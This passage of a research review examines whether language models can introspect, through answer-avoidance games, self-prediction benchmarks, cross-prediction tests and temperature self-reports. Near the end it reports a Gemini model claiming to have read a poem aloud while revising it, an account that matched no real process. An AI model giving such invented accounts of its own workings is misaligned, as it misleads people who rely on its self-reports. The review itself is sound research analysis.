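The model might instead have learned to lower the score of whichever option is leading when it reads that an answer was incorrect. In the running example, A has a score of 2.30. If the message subtracts 3 from this score and leaves the others unchanged, A's probability falls to 0.05, B's rises to 0.57, and the entropy drops to 1.05 nats. A model that did this would also pass all the tests, and it would not need to represent A as "what I said" or "what I would say".

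Training can affect how readily models change their answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a model by rewarding correct answers to single questions. When the model failed a question five times in a row, it gave the same answer all five times in 70 per cent of cases.

They then trained models on repeated attempts, adding only a phrase such as "try again" after each wrong answer. A correct answer earned less the later it came, and there was a penalty for repetition,

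$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts, $E$ is the number of different answers, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Five identical answers cost $0.8\lambda$ and five different ones cost nothing. This training improved accuracy over several attempts by up to 14 per cent.

Liu and colleagues' models could see their earlier attempts, so they could learn to avoid the text in front of them. That habit would be useless in the Second Chance Game, where the old answer is hidden. But when a model repeats itself so often, the visible answer is usually also the one it is currently most likely to give, so it can escape the penalty by avoiding either. Training of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two habits, and avoiding the currently most likely answer would still work in the game. If OpenAI's post-training included more exchanges like this,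 that would also explain why the results differ by developer. Ackerman's evidence for an effect of post-training therefore supports this explanation about as well as it supports self-modelling.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found some evidence that models have a general tendency to abandon answers. He challenged the answers of four small open models without giving any reason, and altered the models' internal activity to try to stop them from giving up correct answers. Wherever this worked, it also made them less likely to correct wrong answers. So the same internal process may push a model away from its answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

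Other results suggest that negative words alone do little. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that a written record of a failed move made models less likely to repeat a mistake they were already inclined to make. A record that gave no hint of failure had almost the same effect on how much the models' earlier preferences influenced the move. A record that described the move without writing it out suppressed strongly preferred moves less. So these models seem to have reacted mainly to the text of the move, which the Second Chance Game doesn't include. On a code-repair task, however, Gumaan found that an error message did push models away from the program that had produced it.

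A learned reaction should count as self-modelling in a thin sense, because the leading option is information about how the model would behave, and the model uses it to adjust its answer. The information comes from inside the model, but this is true of nearly everything a model does. As Singh and colleagues point out, a model that classifies the sentiment of a text also reads its own hidden states, and nobody takes this as evidence of introspection. The reaction would be much more interesting if the model could use the same information for another purpose.

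Ackerman designed his games to require "arbitrary and novel responses" so that models couldn't rely on familiar patterns. Delegating to a simulated teammate is fairly unusual for a chat model, but giving a different answer after being told that the last one was wrong must be among the most familiar responses. A researcher could make the task less familiar by asking for the letter *after* the old answer, so that A calls for B, B for C, and D for A. A model that knows it would have said C should then answer D, while a model that only lowers its leading option would still tend to give its second choice, whatever its letter. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might know its old answer but be unable to perform the extra step without writing it down.

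### Working out the answer again in writing

A model that can write out its reasoning before it answers has an easier way to succeed, one that doesn't require knowing in advance what it would have said. It can work through the question, reach answer A, read A in its own reasoning and then choose a different answer.

This can't explain the strongest results in Ackerman's table if those models gave a letter without reasoning first, since all four that passed on GPQA did so without a thinking mode. It could explain why the thinking Gemini models had significant lifts on both sets. It would also be a serious possible explanation in any rerun with current models that reason before replying.

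A model can respond to criticism very differently when it has more room to write. In Lee's experiments, Qwen3-4B gained no accuracy from being challenged when its replies were limited to 96 tokens. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 per cent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. In Ackerman's stories about rooms and containers, several recent models reached human-level performance on the self-knowledge task once they could reason in writing, often by copying out parts of the story and the rules.

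If the model does use its new answer as a guide to the old one, this should count as self-modelling. Ackerman recommends the same strategy to the person retaking an old test, and it would be odd to accept it from a person but refuse it from a model because the model wrote its first thought down. It is poor evidence of introspection, though, because anyone who read the reasoning would know about A too, just as anyone in the room could read the thermometer in Song and colleagues' example.

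However, a model that reasons again may not be thinking about its old answer. It may respond to the criticism by solving the problem more carefully and finding a better answer. This kind of self-correction requires knowledge of the subject but not self-knowledge, and Lee's results fit it at least as well as they fit deliberate avoidance.

On questions that the model got right at baseline, a model that carefully solves the question again should usually reach the correct answer A and keep it, whereas a model trying to avoid its old answer would reach A and reject it. The thinking models' change rates on these questions would therefore distinguish the two behaviors better than their overall lifts do.

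A more direct test would interrupt the model after it has written its candidate answer, change that answer from A to C, and let it continue. If the model then avoided C and was willing to choose A, it would be relying on the written answer to identify what it would have said. If it still avoided A, it must have used either its earlier reasoning or its own ranking of the options. Repeating the test with the earlier reasoning also removed would show which.

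## Can a model say in advance what it would answer?

In the Second Chance Game, a model never states what it thinks its old answer was, so Ackerman has to infer this from the option it moves to. A more direct method, called self-prediction, is to ask the model. A researcher asks it in one conversation what it would answer to a question, then asks the question itself in a separate conversation. The forecast is right if it matches the answer.

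Self-prediction avoids some of the game's problems. The model doesn't receive a false message that it might disbelieve. Random and implausible choices are no longer serious alternative explanations for success, because they produce wrong forecasts instead of changed answers. A forecast can also cover more than the answer itself, such as how often the model would give it.

Context noise can still make a model that predicts its own answers well look worse, because asking for a forecast changes the wording around the question. Self-prediction also relies on the kind of verbal reports that Ackerman wanted to avoid, although a researcher can at least check a forecast against what the model does.

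### Forecasting an answer without giving it

The main risk is that the model just answers the question. It can ignore the words "What would you answer to" and give its usual answer, which would count as a correct prediction even though the model hadn't predicted anything. If the extra words never affected its answers, it would get a perfect score.

To prevent this, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asks the model for a property of the answer it would give, such as the second character, and doesn't let it reason in writing first. In the running example, a researcher could ask whether the model would choose one of B and D. The correct reply is "no", which the model can't produce just by answering A.

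But this adds a second step, and a model may fail at it even after getting the first right. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, tested something similar with arithmetic. They asked a model to evaluate an expression such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2) and, separately, 2 × 3. They then replaced 2 × 3 in the expression with the model's answer, giving 6 + (6 / 2), and checked whether the final result stayed the same. GPT-4 and davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, were consistent less than half the time. In 90 per cent of the inconsistent cases across all the models, the model had got the smaller calculation right.

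Some of those expressions were long and used numbers up to 999, so this is partly a test of hard arithmetic. A model may know its answer and still fail a question about a property of that answer. It may also pass by guessing, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time.

### The first results were mostly negative

Chen and colleagues also tested self-prediction. They took passages from 400 Wikipedia articles and the opening turns of 400 everyday dialogues, and recorded how four GPT-3 models continued each one. A model then saw the passage again with five possible continuations, each between one and six words long, and had to pick the one it would have written. One was its own, three came from the other models, and one came from the source. The Wikipedia articles were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorized them.

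Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, and the three smaller models did no better. The largest, davinci-003, was right in 26 to 31 per cent of the Wikipedia cases and 30 to 37 per cent of the dialogues, depending on the length of the continuation. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 reached 59.9 per cent on six-word continuations of dialogues.

These low scores are striking because a model's own continuation is made of the words it found most likely, so it could usually have succeeded simply by picking the likeliest of the five options. The smaller models may just have been bad at multiple-choice questions, since they showed no preference for any of the options. GPT-4's score is also hard to interpret, because three of the four wrong options came from much weaker models. GPT-4 might have rejected those because they were badly written, although it also had to reject the human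 continuation.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) tests what models know about themselves. In one of its tasks, Predict Tokens, a model has to predict its own output. In another, it sees two pieces of text and has to pick the one it is more likely to have written. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reused this second task. Recognition is weaker evidence of self-prediction, because the model only has to judge text that is already in front of it. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' test with five continuations.

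### Nine questions about a model's own behaviour

The broadest test so far is the benchmark that Zeng and colleagues published in August 2026. It has nine tasks, most of which concern the effect of an edit to a prompt:

| What the model has to do | What the researchers compare it with |
|---|---|
| Say whether an edit will change its answer | Whether its most common answer changed |
| Predict its full output | The output it gave |
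| Estimate how likely an edit is to change its answer | How often answers to the two prompts differed |
| Estimate how likely it is to answer correctly | The share of its answers that were correct |
| Recall how confident it was in an answer | The confidence it gave along with the answer |
| Pick which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | The edit that changed it most often |
| Pick which of three parts of a prompt affects its answer most | The part whose removal changed it most often |
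| Write an edit that would change its answer | Whether the edit worked |
| Estimate how likely a feature is to appear in its output | The share of outputs that had the feature |

The prompts come from existing test sets on school mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. For each one, Zeng and colleagues run the model on the original and edited prompts and record what it does, then ask for the forecast in a separate conversation. They score a yes-or-no or multiple-choice forecast as right or wrong. If the model gives a probability $r$ and the measured rate is $g$, the score is

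$$1 - (r - g)^2$$

In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability of 0.92 that its code would call at least one of a list of built-in functions. Only one of five samples did so, a rate of 0.20, so the forecast scored about 0.48.

Zeng and colleagues measure how often an edit changes an answer by comparing every run on the original prompt with every run on the edited one. This rate includes sampling noise, so in the running example at temperature 1, the answers would differ in 63.5 per cent of comparisons even if the edit had no effect. A model could therefore forecast the rate well from how much its answers vary between runs, without any information about the edit.

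Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once for their main ranking of 18 models. They requested temperature 0, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models run at temperature 1 when thinking is switched on. Some of the recorded changes in those models may therefore be noise, which no model could forecast. However, Zeng and colleagues found that using more runs made little difference to the overall score of a small Llama model.

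The models could also reason before forecasting, so they could work out their answer in writing and then describe it. As in the game, succeeding this way is poor evidence of introspection.

### Beating a forecaster that always says no

Suppose a model's answer changes after only 5 per cent of the edits. If it always says "no" when asked whether an edit will change its answer, it scores 0.95 without knowing anything about any particular edit. Zeng and colleagues use this example to explain why they compare each model with a dummy predictor, a simple rule that gives the same forecast every time. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, the rule gives whichever answer is most often right for that model. For probabilities, it gives the average of the measured rates. The skill score is then

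$$\text{skill} = \text{raw score} - \text{score of the dummy predictor}$$

Always saying "no" has a skill of $0.95 - 0.95 = 0$. A skill above zero means the forecasts contain information about individual items.

However, forecasts can contain such information and still have a skill below zero. Suppose five of 100 edits change the model's answer, and the model correctly predicts four of those changes but wrongly predicts a change for six other edits. This is far better than guessing, but the model is right on only 93 edits and its skill is $-0.02$. When changes are rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber the changes the model correctly predicts, which makes its skill negative.

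The highest possible skill score also depends on the dummy predictor. A perfect forecaster would gain only 0.05 here, but could gain 0.50 on a task where half the answers change. Ackerman's normalized lift corrects for this by dividing by the largest possible rise, but the skill score doesn't. An average skill score over several tasks therefore depends most on the tasks where the dummy predictor does badly.

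Without a dummy predictor, though, a self-knowledge score can be misleading. In one part of *AwarenessBench*, a model answers a very hard question and then says whether it knows how to solve it. Li and colleagues count this reply as correct if it matches whether the model's answer was right. A model that got 20 per cent of the questions right and always said "no" would therefore score 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choice, the baseline they use.

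### What a sensible solver would do

The arithmetic problem that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mispredicted suggests how models make these forecasts. The problem asks for the combined weight of two people, and its figures imply that one of them, Alex, weighs 498 pounds. Zeng and colleagues added a misleading note giving Alex's recorded weight as 497. When the two models solved the edited problem, they noticed the contradiction and usually followed the note. When asked to forecast their answers, both said they would ignore the note and do the calculation.

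Claude Opus 4.7 made the same forecast for much the same reason. It followed the note in only three of ten runs, so its most common answer didn't change and its forecast counted as correct. Opus happened to behave more like a careful solver than the other two models did, but nothing in the forecasts reflects that difference, since all three described what a careful solver ought to do.

Opus made a similar mistake on a problem about how many hours two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle. The prompt also told it to give a smaller number than it calculated. Opus ignored this instruction in all five runs and gave the correct answer of 1. But when it had to pick the part of the prompt that affected its answer most, it chose that instruction. Removing the instruction changed none of the answers, while removing the request for an answer in hours changed all of them. Opus judged the instruction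 by its wording and didn't predict that it would ignore it.

Zeng and colleagues chose these failures as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common the pattern is. But the examples do show that a model can give a sensible forecast, with good reasons, based only on the prompt.

### Small gains over the dummy predictor

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall skill of the 18 models, at 0.147 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. On the yes-or-no question about edits, some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several of the models that are strongest in general.

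Even these low scores may overstate what the models know about themselves. For two of the nine tasks, predicting the full output and writing an edit, Zeng and colleagues set the dummy predictor's score to zero, so the whole raw score counts as skill. They report results by task for three open models, which we can use to separate these two tasks from the rest:

| Model, before training | All nine tasks | Predicting the output | Writing an edit | Average of the other seven |
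|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.174 | 0.492 | −0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.489 | 0.572 | −0.013 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.341 | 0.570 | −0.027 |

On average, all three models did worse than the dummy predictor on the other seven tasks. Their positive results come mainly from two tasks that need little self-knowledge. In one version of the output task, the model sees a question and must predict its own answer, so it can just answer the question. In another version, it sees its earlier answer and must predict what it would say after an edit, so repeating that answer often works.

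Writing an edit can be just as easy. One model had to edit a question about the number of artworks in a society's first annual exhibition so that its answer would change. It replaced "first" with "second", and anyone could predict that this would change the answer.

### Does it help to see the old answer?

Zeng and colleagues also tried different versions of their prompts on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two of these comparisons are directly relevant to whether a model knows what it would have said.

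In the standard version of the yes-or-no task, the prompt sometimes includes the model's answer to the original question and sometimes leaves it out. The average score was 0.756 in this version and 0.764 when the prompt always included the answer. With 600 forecasts per version, chance could easily produce that difference. The models may already have known their original answers, so seeing them added nothing. Or they may have known the answers but been unable to tell what an edit would do, which is the harder part of the task.

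The second comparison gives a clearer result. When the models estimated their chance of answering correctly, the standard prompt included the correct answer. A model that knew what it would say could compare its own answer with the correct one and give a probability close to 0 or 1. The average score was 0.789, but a model that always said 0.5 would score at least 0.75 under this formula, whatever the true rates were. Hiding the correct answer lowered the average only to 0.759, and keeping the answer but changing the reply format lowered it by about as much.

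So these models made little use of a comparison that should have been easy if they knew what they would answer. On one question about social bias, Opus 4.7 was shown the correct answer and noted that it might be inclined to choose a different option, but still estimated a 60 per cent chance that it would answer correctly. It chose the other option in all five runs.

### Naming one's own second choice

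A tenth task, which Zeng and colleagues leave out of the main ranking, is the closest to the Second Chance Game. In half of it, the model must answer the question, "What is the second most likely answer you would give to the problem above?" Ackerman infers this second choice from the model's behaviour in the second-choice test. In the other half, the model must give the difference between the probabilities of its top two answers. In the running example, the correct replies would be B and 0.20.

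The researchers find the true values by reading the model's token probabilities when it has to reply with a single letter, which limits the task to open models. They use only the social-bias questions, which have three options, so a model that knew its first choice and guessed between the other two would be right half the time.

Adding this task to the other nine lowered the overall skill of all seven models tested, by between 0.008 and 0.040. If the new average weights all ten tasks equally, skill on the tenth task alone works out to about −0.02 for the best two models and −0.33 for the worst, GPT-OSS-20B, so none of them beat the dummy predictor.

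This figure combines the two halves of the task and counts unreadable replies as failures, so it doesn't show how well the models named their second choices. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes reached its output limit before giving an answer. But the result suggests that a model could move to its second choice in the Second Chance Game and still be unable to say what that choice is. None of these seven models was among those Ackerman tested in detail, so we don't yet know whether the same model can do one and not the other.

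Another problem is that a model may predict its own second choice from how popular the options are with people in general. Late in its training on this task, GPT-OSS-20B was asked who is "unambiguously" the greatest basketball player of all time, and one option said that people would disagree. The model reasoned that Michael Jordan was the most commonly cited answer and LeBron James the next most popular, so it named James as its second choice, which was wrong. This kind of reasoning from the obvious answer could also produce a good result in the game.

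### Knowing that an answer is stable

Predicting accuracy is a related but different task, because a model could predict how settled its answer is without predicting the answer itself. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, where accuracy means the probability the model gives to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the average correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of this rise may come from a change in how confidence was measured, since the researchers asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' confidence from their internal activity.

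They then compared this confidence with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $M$ the number of options. In the running example this is $1 - 1.14/1.39$, or about 0.18. On the earlier confident question, where A had a probability of 0.97, it is about 0.88. If A were wrong there, the model's accuracy would be at most 0.02, even though its consistency was high.

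On medical questions, one Qwen model's confidence correlated more with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81), and it was often very confident on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions were much more like the training questions, its confidence correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Across the ten models, confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy on the science and medical questions. The ability to predict consistency appeared early in training and carried over to other subjects, while the ability to predict accuracy came later and was limited to questions similar to the training data.

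The most general skill the models learned was predicting whether they would keep giving the same answer. This isn't enough for the Second Chance Game because consistency, like entropy, doesn't identify the letter to avoid. Predicting consistency would be more useful in the Delegate Game, where a model only has to decide whether to answer, and this could help explain why some models do better in one game than in the other.

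It is also debatable whether this counts as self-prediction. The training changed the models so much that they could no longer answer the questions, so Yax and colleagues had in effect turned each model into a predictor of its original version. The predictor starts with the same knowledge as the original, but it never has to produce the answer it is predicting.

### What training improved

Zeng and colleagues also trained models to predict themselves, but across all their tasks and without taking away the ability to answer. They collected examples of each model's behaviour, asked the model to predict it, and rewarded accurate predictions. They gave an extra 0.5 points for a reply in the right format.

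Training raised the overall skill of all three open models, from −0.007 to 0.092 for Llama, from 0.108 to 0.120 for Qwen and from 0.080 to 0.127 for GPT-OSS. Training on a single task often improved skill on other tasks too, although unevenly.

Some of this improvement is only better formatting. Because unreadable replies get the lowest score, the raw score on most tasks is the share of readable replies, $p$, multiplied by the average score of those replies, $q$. If $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and $q$ from 0.70 to 0.75, the raw score rises from 0.42 to 0.675, but most of the gain comes from $p$. Zeng and colleagues calculate the part due to better forecasts as

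$$\frac{p_0 + p_1}{2}\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

where 0 and 1 mean before and after training. In this invented example it is about 0.04 of the total gain of 0.255. In their experiments, better forecasts accounted for 88 per cent of the gain in Qwen, 45 per cent in Llama and 38 per cent in GPT-OSS. The largest share belongs to the model that improved least.

Better forecasts need not mean more knowledge about individual items, either. If we again leave out the two tasks with a zero baseline, the average skill after training is 0.000 for Llama, −0.002 for Qwen and −0.001 for GPT-OSS, which is almost exactly level with the dummy predictor. The models may have mostly learned their typical behaviour, for example that edits seldom change their answers.

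The average does leave out some real differences. Llama's skill at picking the most disruptive of three edits rose from −0.058 to 0.112, so it had learned something about particular edits. But what it learned might be true of most language models, not just Llama.

### Explaining another model just as well

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the trained models had information specific to themselves by having them predict each other's behaviour. If Llama has information about itself that Qwen lacks, it should predict its own behaviour better than Qwen can. But after training on how often edits change answers, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did.

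Qwen and GPT-OSS, on the other hand, did predict themselves best:

| Forecaster | Skill at predicting Qwen3-8B | Skill at predicting GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.067 | 0.125 |

Zeng and colleagues label these figures as skill at estimating how often an edit changes an answer. But the self-prediction scores are the same as the two models' overall skill on all nine tasks after this training. On that estimation task alone, they report −0.025 for Qwen and 0.006 for GPT-OSS. The table therefore probably covers the whole benchmark, including the two tasks that a model can do well by answering questions or making obvious edits. A model that predicts its output by answering the question has an advantage in predicting itself, because its own answer is the one it has to match.

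Zeng and colleagues conclude that their training improves self-modelling but doesn't consistently produce introspection, and that success seems to depend at least as much on the forecaster's general ability as on whose behaviour it is predicting. The Llama result fits this well, since Llama was a much weaker forecaster to begin with. But it doesn't show that Llama lacks privileged access, because a weak forecaster with some private information can still be less accurate than a strong one without any. A fair comparison needs an outside forecaster of similar ability.

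## Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model can forecast its own answers accurately using only clues that an outside observer also has, such as the wording of the question or the model's usual behaviour. Cross-prediction tests whether the model has useful information that the observer lacks. A researcher gives a second model the same questions and the same record of the first model's behaviour, and asks it to forecast the first model's answers. If the first model has privileged access to useful information, its forecasts should be more accurate than the second model's.

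The comparison has to run in both directions, because one of the two may simply be the better forecaster. Write $a_{ij}$ for the accuracy of model $i$ when it predicts model $j$. The average advantage of predicting oneself is then

$$\frac{(a_{11} - a_{21}) + (a_{22} - a_{12})}{2}$$

If model 1 is better at forecasting in general, $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$ both rise, and the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If model 2 is hard for any model to predict, $a_{22}$ and $a_{12}$ both fall, and that effect cancels in the same way.

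### Training models on their own behaviour

This form of the method comes from Binder and colleagues, who note that a 2022 study had tried a version of it for predicting whether an answer would be correct. Binder and colleagues first gave a model ordinary prompts at temperature 0 and recorded its replies. They then trained it on hypothetical questions about those replies, such as what the second character would have been. The model also had to predict one of the first three words, whether a number would be even, whether the answer would be one of two given options, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking action.

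Each model trained on about 30,000 examples from six datasets, which included unfinished Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and school science questions. The test covered the same kinds of property but used six other datasets, including lists of animals and a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. Part of this rise may only reflect fewer refusals, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and Binder and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong forecast. Before training, most models' forecasts matched their own behaviour no better than they matched other models' behaviour.

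For the cross-prediction test, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples. The main results for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o were:

| Forecaster | Accuracy in predicting Llama 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself best, with an average advantage of about 15 percentage points by the formula above. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 points.

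More data did not close the gap. When Binder and colleagues varied the number of training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000. They also checked whether training had merely made the models' answers more uniform and therefore easier to predict. The results held when they selected test prompts so that the answers were as varied after training as before.

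The trained models could also forecast how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. A well-calibrated forecast of the answer's second character would give "a" a 70 per cent chance and "e" 30 per cent. On this task, training on its own behaviour reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while the outside forecaster's error was 21.3. Llama's improvement is impressive because the training examples contained only the single answer given at temperature 0, not how likely the alternatives were.

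However, Llama had no clear advantage in calibration when it predicted whether its answer would be among certain options. That property is the closest to the Second Chance Game.

### Do the forecasts follow a change in behaviour?

If a model had only memorized facts about itself during training, its forecasts of its own behaviour should become outdated when that behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4o further on 1,000 replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts. This changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts too. The new training included no hypothetical questions, so it contained no correct forecasts of GPT-4o's new behaviour.

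They then asked for forecasts on prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed. For example, if it now continued a list of countries with "China" instead of "Somalia", the correct second character was "h", not "o". The forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. GPT-4 gave similar results, but GPT-3.5's were weaker.

Memorized facts about the old behaviour can't easily explain this. But the experiment didn't test how well another model could predict the change from the same 1,000 replies. With more than 1,000 replies, the models began to lose their ability to predict themselves.

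Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out in its middle layers that it would continue with "Fuji", then extract the second letter, "u", in later layers. A forecast made this way would automatically follow any change in the model's answers.

Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access but deny that it shows introspection in their stronger sense, because the model need not represent any of its states as its own. It might just answer the question and then process the answer. This is possible even when the model is asked only for the second character of its answer, because it can work out the answer internally and take the character from that. It would need the same two steps to give the second letter of a mountain's name, which wouldn't count as self-knowledge.

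### Where the advantage disappears

Self-simulation should fail when the reply is too long to work out before the first word. Binder and colleagues found that models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict how long their reply would be, who the main character of their story would be, or whether their film review would be positive.

The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" After training, Llama predicted its own reaction correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's reaction 76.5 per cent of the time. Of Binder's tasks, this one is the most like being told that an earlier answer was wrong, and GPT-4o could match Llama at it using only public clues.

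Training on self-prediction also didn't produce broader self-knowledge. After the training, GPT-4o's score on the Situational Awareness Dataset's Predict Tokens task rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but its score on the whole dataset rose only from 0.47 to 0.48. A version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49 on the whole dataset.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in models and test its causes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". They then trained models to predict whether prompt edits like this would change their behaviour.

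The training improved the forecasts, even for prompts from new sources. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict each other, the outside forecaster did as well as the model trained to predict itself. They also gave an outside forecaster three kinds of tool for reading a target model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions. The target model may have little private information relevant to this task, although the tools could have missed it.

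So Binder's result has held up poorly beyond short, immediate answers. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction in their tests, most of which involved edits. This pattern fits self-simulation quite well, because a model can work out one short reply internally but would have to work out and compare two replies to predict the effect of a challenge or an edit.

### Is the outside model just too different?

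Even the advantage on short answers may reflect which other model was chosen for comparison. Suppose a forecaster ignores the record of the other model's behaviour, works out its own answer and reports that answer's second character. It might be right about itself 95 per cent of the time, about a near-twin 90 per cent and about an unrelated model 40 per cent. Its self-advantage under the formula would be large over the unrelated model and small over the twin, even though it used the same method each time.

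In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) built a test that controls for this similarity. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some were unrelated, some belonged to the same family, and some differed only in the random seed used for training.

The first experiment used pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. For each pair, the researchers measured which sentence a model was more likely to produce:

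$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \ln P(S_1) - \ln P(S_2)$$

If a model gives the first sentence three times the probability of the second, the difference in their log probabilities is about 1.1. The researchers then asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and calculated the same kind of difference, $\Delta\text{Meta}$, from the probabilities of its possible replies. When a prompt showed both sentences, they averaged $\Delta\text{Meta}$ over the two orders.

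If a model can consult its own probabilities, its $\Delta\text{Meta}$ should match its own $\Delta\text{Direct}$ better than it matches another model's, even when the two models are very similar. Song and colleagues tested this on the 294 pairs where at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed. (On easier pairs every model would give the same answer, so there would be nothing private to detect.)

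All the models judged grammar better than chance, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. It was not significantly higher within a model than between related models, and it was only 0.03 lower between unrelated ones. After Song and colleagues controlled for how similar two models' probabilities were, the correlation was 0.05 higher between unrelated models than within a model.

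In a second experiment, models chose which of two words better continued a text, using four sets of 1,000 items. Two sets came from Wikipedia and recent news, where models tend to agree because there is a right answer. The other two used meaningless sentences and random strings of words, where preferences should be more specific to each model. Again, no model had an advantage in predicting itself once similarity was taken into account.

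This is a good control, but a model's failure to predict itself better than a nearly identical model does is weak evidence on its own. A perfect copy would predict the model as well as the model predicts itself, however much the model knew about its own states. The stronger evidence is that the models also had no advantage over less similar models beyond what similarity would explain.

The questions also didn't ask the models about themselves. A model asked for the better English sentence should choose the grammatical one, even if it knows it would be more likely to write the other. A low correlation therefore shows that judging grammar and producing sentences draw on different information, but it doesn't show that a model would be unable to predict what it would write if asked.

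Song and colleagues also did not train the models to predict themselves. Their results therefore agree with Binder's finding that models do this badly without training, and leave open whether training can make a model better at predicting itself than a nearly identical model is at predicting it.

### When similar models hide private information

Similarity can also make a test miss private information that a model has about itself. If two models nearly always succeed on the same questions, one can predict the other from its own performance, so any private information the other has makes little difference to the score.

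*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found signs that a model can predict itself better than another model can. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity as it read the question or a different model's. On the full test sets, both kinds of classifier did about equally well. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones, which could have hidden any advantage from using a model's own activity.

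The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity now gave an advantage of about 5 per cent in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but it still gave none in mathematics.

This selection may exaggerate the advantage, because it handicaps the outside classifier by making any signal of the outside model's own success misleading. But the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics, so the result for facts is probably not just a side effect of the method. It may arise because models can differ in which facts they can retrieve, even when they find the same questions hard.

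The classifiers show that the models contain the information, but not that they can use it. When models make the forecast, knowing more about the subject can matter more than predicting oneself. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the right answers. The test was repeated without the answers, which was intended to remove this advantage, and again there was little sign of private self-knowledge.

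A model seems to have an advantage over other models in learning to describe its own internal features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final performance, depending on the measure, with only 0.8 per cent of the training data. Qwen3-8B, learning to describe Llama's features, reached 24 to 66 per cent of its own final performance, which was lower than Llama's. Llama may have this advantage simply because it already processes patterns of this kind, while Qwen has to learn an unfamiliar format.

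### Can a model tell its own temperature?

Asking a model about its temperature setting is an appealing test of introspection because people have no such setting, so the model can't just copy human descriptions. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan asked an early Gemini model to write a short sentence about elephants and judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

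Comşa and Shanahan offer these as illustrations and note that the model's judgement was not always accurate. They count the successes as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the model's report. They don't count another example, in which Gemini wrote a poem and claimed to have read it aloud several times while revising it. No process inside the model corresponded to that claim, which probably imitated human accounts of writing.

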